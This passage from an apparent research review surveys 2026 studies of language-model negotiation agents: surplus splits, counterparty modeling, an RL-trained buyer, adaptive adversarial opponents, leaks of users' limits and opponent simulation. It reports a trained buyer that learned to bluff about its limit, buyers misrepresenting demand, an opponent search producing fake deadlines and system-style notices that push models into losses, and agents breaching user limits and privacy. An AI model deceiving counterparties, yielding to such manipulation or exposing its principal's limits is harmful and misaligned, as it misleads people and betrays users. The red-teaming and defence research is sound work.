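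The buyer got 71% of the surplus when its discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40% when the values were swapped. The benchmark predicts 91% and 13%, so the models responded in the right direction but less than half as strongly as predicted.

A firm that loses money from every delay can still instruct its agent to bargain as if delay didn't matter. Following the instruction adds little delay, because a round between two language models takes seconds. This is a problem for the slow-learning methods described earlier, which work only if the counterparty is less patient than the learner.

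Bargaining results also vary with the company that made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the three strongest models bargained with each other, Gemini 3 Pro got 67% as a buyer, and Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. What an offering agent has learned about one model's responses may therefore not apply to another's.

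Some buyers also tried to hide their demand. Liang and Xu classified the models' written reasoning and found that high-demand buyers planned to pass as low-demand buyers at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation, compared with 1.3% for buyers whose demand was low. In theory, high-demand buyers should imitate low-demand ones most when they are impatient, but the models did so least in that case.

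Anthropic ran a field trial called Project Deal, in which agents based on its Claude models traded employees' belongings without a person approving each step. According to Liang and Xu, agents based on more capable models sold for more and bought for less. Liu (2026) adds in *Faithful Delegates?* that the users didn't notice the difference. Liang and Xu's own results suggest that a stronger model reliably wins only against weaker models from the same company.

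### Knowing the other side's priorities without using them

An agent that knows what its counterparty wants should be able to concede terms it cares little about in return for terms it values. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested this with two copies of Qwen3-235B bargaining over a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, delivery date, model and warranty, and each agent had its own random weights for them. In some negotiations, one or both agents also received a ranked summary of the other's preferences.

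The table shows the results for 100 negotiations in each condition. A utility of 0 is the point at which an agent would walk away, and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Knowing the buyer's priorities didn't help the seller. When only the seller had this information, the buyer's utility rose by 0.069, which is more than three standard errors by this report's calculation. The seller's utility fell by 0.044, but that could be chance.

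The models could use the information to identify the other side's priorities. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the statements in informed buyers' reasoning about the seller's main priorities were correct. Informed sellers also identified what the buyer wanted, though more slowly, but then conceded it. When the two sides preferred different options for features such as the model or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that conceded on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers that didn't.

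ST-CR, the cone-refinement algorithm, has the opposite strengths. It learns about preferences slowly but never gives anything away. The language models' weakness also makes them poor at the fixed-pie lie, because a liar has to use the other side's priorities to get a better deal for itself.

The final price in the negotiations closely followed the first price that either side mentioned, and had little to do with how much either agent cared about price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in older models. When the seller of a camera opened at $550 instead of $520, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid about $12 more on average.

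Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem by making each agent write down what it would give and what it wanted in return before every offer. Deals between informed agents came no closer to Pareto optimality, and the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. The proposed exchanges made sense individually, but the agents didn't combine them into a plan for the whole negotiation.

### Hostile sellers and a buyer trained for profit

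Training can make a model much better at turning a negotiation to its advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B to buy products from another copy of the same model. In this kind of training, a model practises a task many times and a program scores the results. If the buyer's budget is $B$, the seller's cost is $C$ and they agree on a price $P$, the buyer's reward is

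$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}.$$

When a deal could benefit both sides, the buyer earned its share of the surplus. It earned 0 if the negotiation ended without a deal and −1 if it proposed a price above its budget. The program stopped the seller from selling below cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from that mistake.

Liu and colleagues then tested the trained buyer on 128 new products against the original seller, three hostile versions of it, and a GPT-5.4 seller that the buyer had not faced before. The hostile sellers had instructions to beg for a higher price, to insult and threaten the buyer, or to refuse almost every offer.

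| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding | GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.11 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the untrained models' results against the begging seller to "artificial empathy". But GPT-5.4's reward was barely lower against the begging seller than against the ordinary one, where it was already only 0.40. Insults and stubbornness reduced rewards far more. Even the trained buyer got a reward of only 0.12 against the unyielding seller, because persuasion achieves little against a seller that refuses nearly everything.

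The size of the trained buyer's lead is uncertain. Under the paper's definitions, the average reward should roughly equal the deal rate multiplied by the buyer's average share in completed deals. Against the begging seller, the trained buyer closed 77% of deals with an average share of 0.70, so its average reward should be about 0.54, not 0.70. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, it should be about 0.31, not 0.41. The trained buyer would still be well ahead, because the same calculation gives 0.37 and 0.17 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer.

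The hostile sellers are only a partial test of unfamiliar opponents, because they are the training seller with different instructions. The GPT-5.4 seller is a better test. Against it, the trained buyer's reward was about half of what it got from the ordinary seller, but GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer fell by a similar proportion. The drop therefore seems to come mainly from a tougher seller, and the advantage from training carried over.

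The buyer's opening offers changed during training. They started close to its budget, then fell so low that sellers walked away. After a brief rise they fell again, but by then the buyer had learned to keep the seller negotiating. In one test, the item was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, the buyer's budget was $56, and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and raised its offer to $56 in its second message. The trained model opened at $10, moved up to $25 and then $30, told the seller it could go no higher, and got the cologne for $30.

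That gave the trained buyer 79% of the surplus (an original calculation), but its stated limit was false. The reward depended on price and not on honesty, so training rewarded successful bluffs. Training for profit can therefore make a weak negotiator deceptive. A seller that believed this buyer's refusals would conclude that the buyer valued the cologne at about $30.

Bergemann and colleagues had less success with smaller Qwen3 models. They first trained the models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then restored many of the deals but reversed some of the increase in surplus share. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a loss. Liu and colleagues penalised offers above the budget, which then fell from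 10% of test negotiations to 0.1%.

### Opponents that search for a weakness

An opponent that keeps changing its approach until it finds one that works can do much more harm than a seller with a fixed style, such as begging or insulting. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) built such an opponent from GPT-5.2 in *Profit is the Red Team*. An automated search rewrites the opponent's instructions, tries each version in several games, keeps the most profitable ones and repeats. Profit is the only feedback, so nobody has to tell the opponent which tricks to try.

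In one game, two agents divide 100 units, and each has a cost of 30. A deal creates a total surplus of 40, and both sides get 0 if they don't agree. The table shows the average surplus over 20 negotiations with each target model. The last column shows the target's results after Wang and colleagues added defensive rules to its instructions.

| Target model | Opponent before the search | Opponent after the search | Target after the search | Target with defensive rules |
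|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Every target made a loss on average, although it could have avoided any loss by refusing to deal. The opponent profited least against GPT-5.2, but their surpluses add up to 26, which implies that only about 13 of the 20 negotiations ended in a deal. By this report's calculation, GPT-5.2 lost an average of 20 in those deals. It never accepted a loss when it bargained with a copy of itself in Liang and Xu's game, where it was explicitly instructed to refuse loss-making contracts.

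The results were similar when the models sold the opponent a service that cost them 40 to provide and was worth 80 to the opponent. The opponent's average surplus was above 40 against five of the six models, so those five must sometimes have sold below cost. Against the sixth, GPT-5.2, it still averaged 36.75.

The successful messages contained made-up deadlines and penalties, were formatted as official notices, or gave false explanations of how the game calculated each side's payoff. Wang and colleagues stress that these were mostly negotiation tactics, not attempts to override the target's instructions. But several of their examples are written as if they came from the system running the test, so the distinction isn't very clear.

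Manipulation doesn't change the target's payoffs, but it can make the target miscalculate what an offer is worth. Unlike a counterparty that refuses an offer to hide a preference, the target may be trying to follow the greedy rule when it accepts a harmful deal, so even its acceptances are unreliable evidence of what benefits it.

Tests with a scripted counterparty can miss this weakness. Liu also had a scripted counterparty use false deadlines and invented legal limits against 17 models. Neither tactic had a significant effect on how often the models represented their users faithfully, but instructions hidden in the counterparty's messages lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points. Similar tactics worked much better in Wang and colleagues' experiments, possibly because the opponent could adapt them to each target.

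Wang and colleagues produced the defensive rules by collecting the negotiations with the worst losses and having the target model summarise its mistakes in a short list. Adding this list to the model's instructions made every target's average surplus positive, but the targets still earned only between 1.6 and 9.3, compared with 20 under an equal split. The test used the same opponent that had produced the examples, so it doesn't show how well the rules work against new tactics. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the rules usually still work when the opponent searches again for tactics, though a minority of cases needed more rounds of training.

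Liang and Xu recommend another safeguard, a separate program that checks the profit before the agent accepts a contract. In the game with 100 units, this program would only have to subtract 30 from the agent's share. The opponent's messages couldn't change this calculation, so the program would block every loss. But it couldn't get the agent a better share, because an opponent could still offer 30.01 and keep nearly all the surplus.

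### What a disclosed limit costs

An opponent that knows the agent's reservation value can offer exactly that value without any search. Liu measured how often language models reveal this information when they negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and similar matters for a person. The counterparty in these tests is a program with fixed rules. If the agent reveals its reservation value, the program offers exactly that and makes no further concessions. If the agent reveals a deadline, a lack of alternatives or eagerness to settle, the program concedes at most half of the surplus above the reservation value.

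Liu first tested a simple program that negotiates carefully and never reveals anything. It got 70% of the best achievable surplus on average, but none after Liu added one sentence stating the program's limit. Liu then added a similar sentence to the first message from two language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. The sentence reduced their share of the surplus by 30 and 32 percentage points, respectively, in negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without it and where the model hadn't disclosed its limit on its own.

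The 17 models revealed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and all but one stated the limit more often than they broke it. Gemma 4 26B did best overall, reaching the right outcome without violating the user's limits, instructions or privacy in 75% of cases. The careful program did so in 92% of cases and the weakest models in 6%. Across all models, 48% of completed deals involved at least one such violation, so a high deal rate can be misleading.

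These results may overstate the problem because Liu turned off step-by-step reasoning in models where it was optional, and because the counterparty exploited every disclosure it detected. Liu notes that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they know, which fits what Cosentino and colleagues found about priorities. But a simple program connected to a language model could exploit a known limit every time.

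Telling the model to be discreet helped little. Liu tried several defences on Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded in 30% of cases without them. A checklist of the agent's duties made no significant difference. More elaborate instructions from another benchmark reduced violations, but also cut the deal rate from 59% to 26% and the success rate by 7 points. A program that checked binding actions prevented nearly all unauthorised deals but did nothing to prevent disclosure, because it didn't check the messages.

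A stronger defence would be to keep the limit out of the model's instructions. The model would write the messages, and a separate program that knew the limit would decide which offers to make and accept. The model then couldn't state the limit, whatever the counterparty tried, so this defence should work better against unfamiliar opponents than a list of known tricks.

The offers themselves can still reveal the limit. In the cologne example, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and went to its full $56 budget as soon as the seller refused. Liu's benchmark doesn't count this kind of leak, so a program that makes the offers also needs a strategy that conceals the limit.

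### Simulating the opponent before answering

The defences so far prepare an agent before it meets its opponent, but an agent that meets the same opponent repeatedly could also adapt to it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, prove that no single strategy is best against every opponent in their negotiation games. For any strategy, there is an opponent against which it earns at most $1/m$ of what the best response would earn, where $m$ is the number of messages the agent could send. For example, an opponent might accept a good deal only after one particular message, and the agent can't know in advance which one.

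Memory alone doesn't solve this problem. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times and could read records of their earlier negotiations, their results mostly stayed the same.

The proposed method uses a second language model to imitate the opponent. This model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and predicts its replies. When the prediction is uncertain, the model chooses a reply that favours the agent, to encourage the agent to try new approaches. Before each move, the agent drafts messages for several strategies. It then simulates the rest of the negotiation for each message, with the second model as the opponent, and sends the message that led to the best result. In repeated tests in two negotiation games, agents that used this method improved significantly more than the alternatives.

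Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) also found in *TradeWar* that agents can learn from experience with their opponents. Their agent keeps a short profile of each opponent and a record of how earlier agreements turned out. In a simulation of trade between six countries, its economic score rose from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 episodes. A version that didn't carry lessons from one episode to the next reached 65.2. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the profiles from that of the agent's other memories.

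This kind of adaptation can carry over to new opponents because the agent builds a new model of each one. But it needs several negotiations with the same opponent, so it offers little protection in a first meeting. It also assumes that the opponent's past behaviour predicts what it will accept.

A patient opponent can exploit that assumption. The simulation method is based on smooth fictitious play, in which a player responds to the average of its opponent's past moves, with some randomness. The mathematical guarantee applies to games with a fixed list of moves, and it limits only ordinary regret. As in the earlier pricing example, that doesn't protect a seller from a buyer who refuses good prices on purpose. Such a buyer would teach the imitation to refuse high prices, and the simulations would then favour a low one. The method's optimism might lead the seller to test a higher price occasionally,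 but the buyer could refuse that too.
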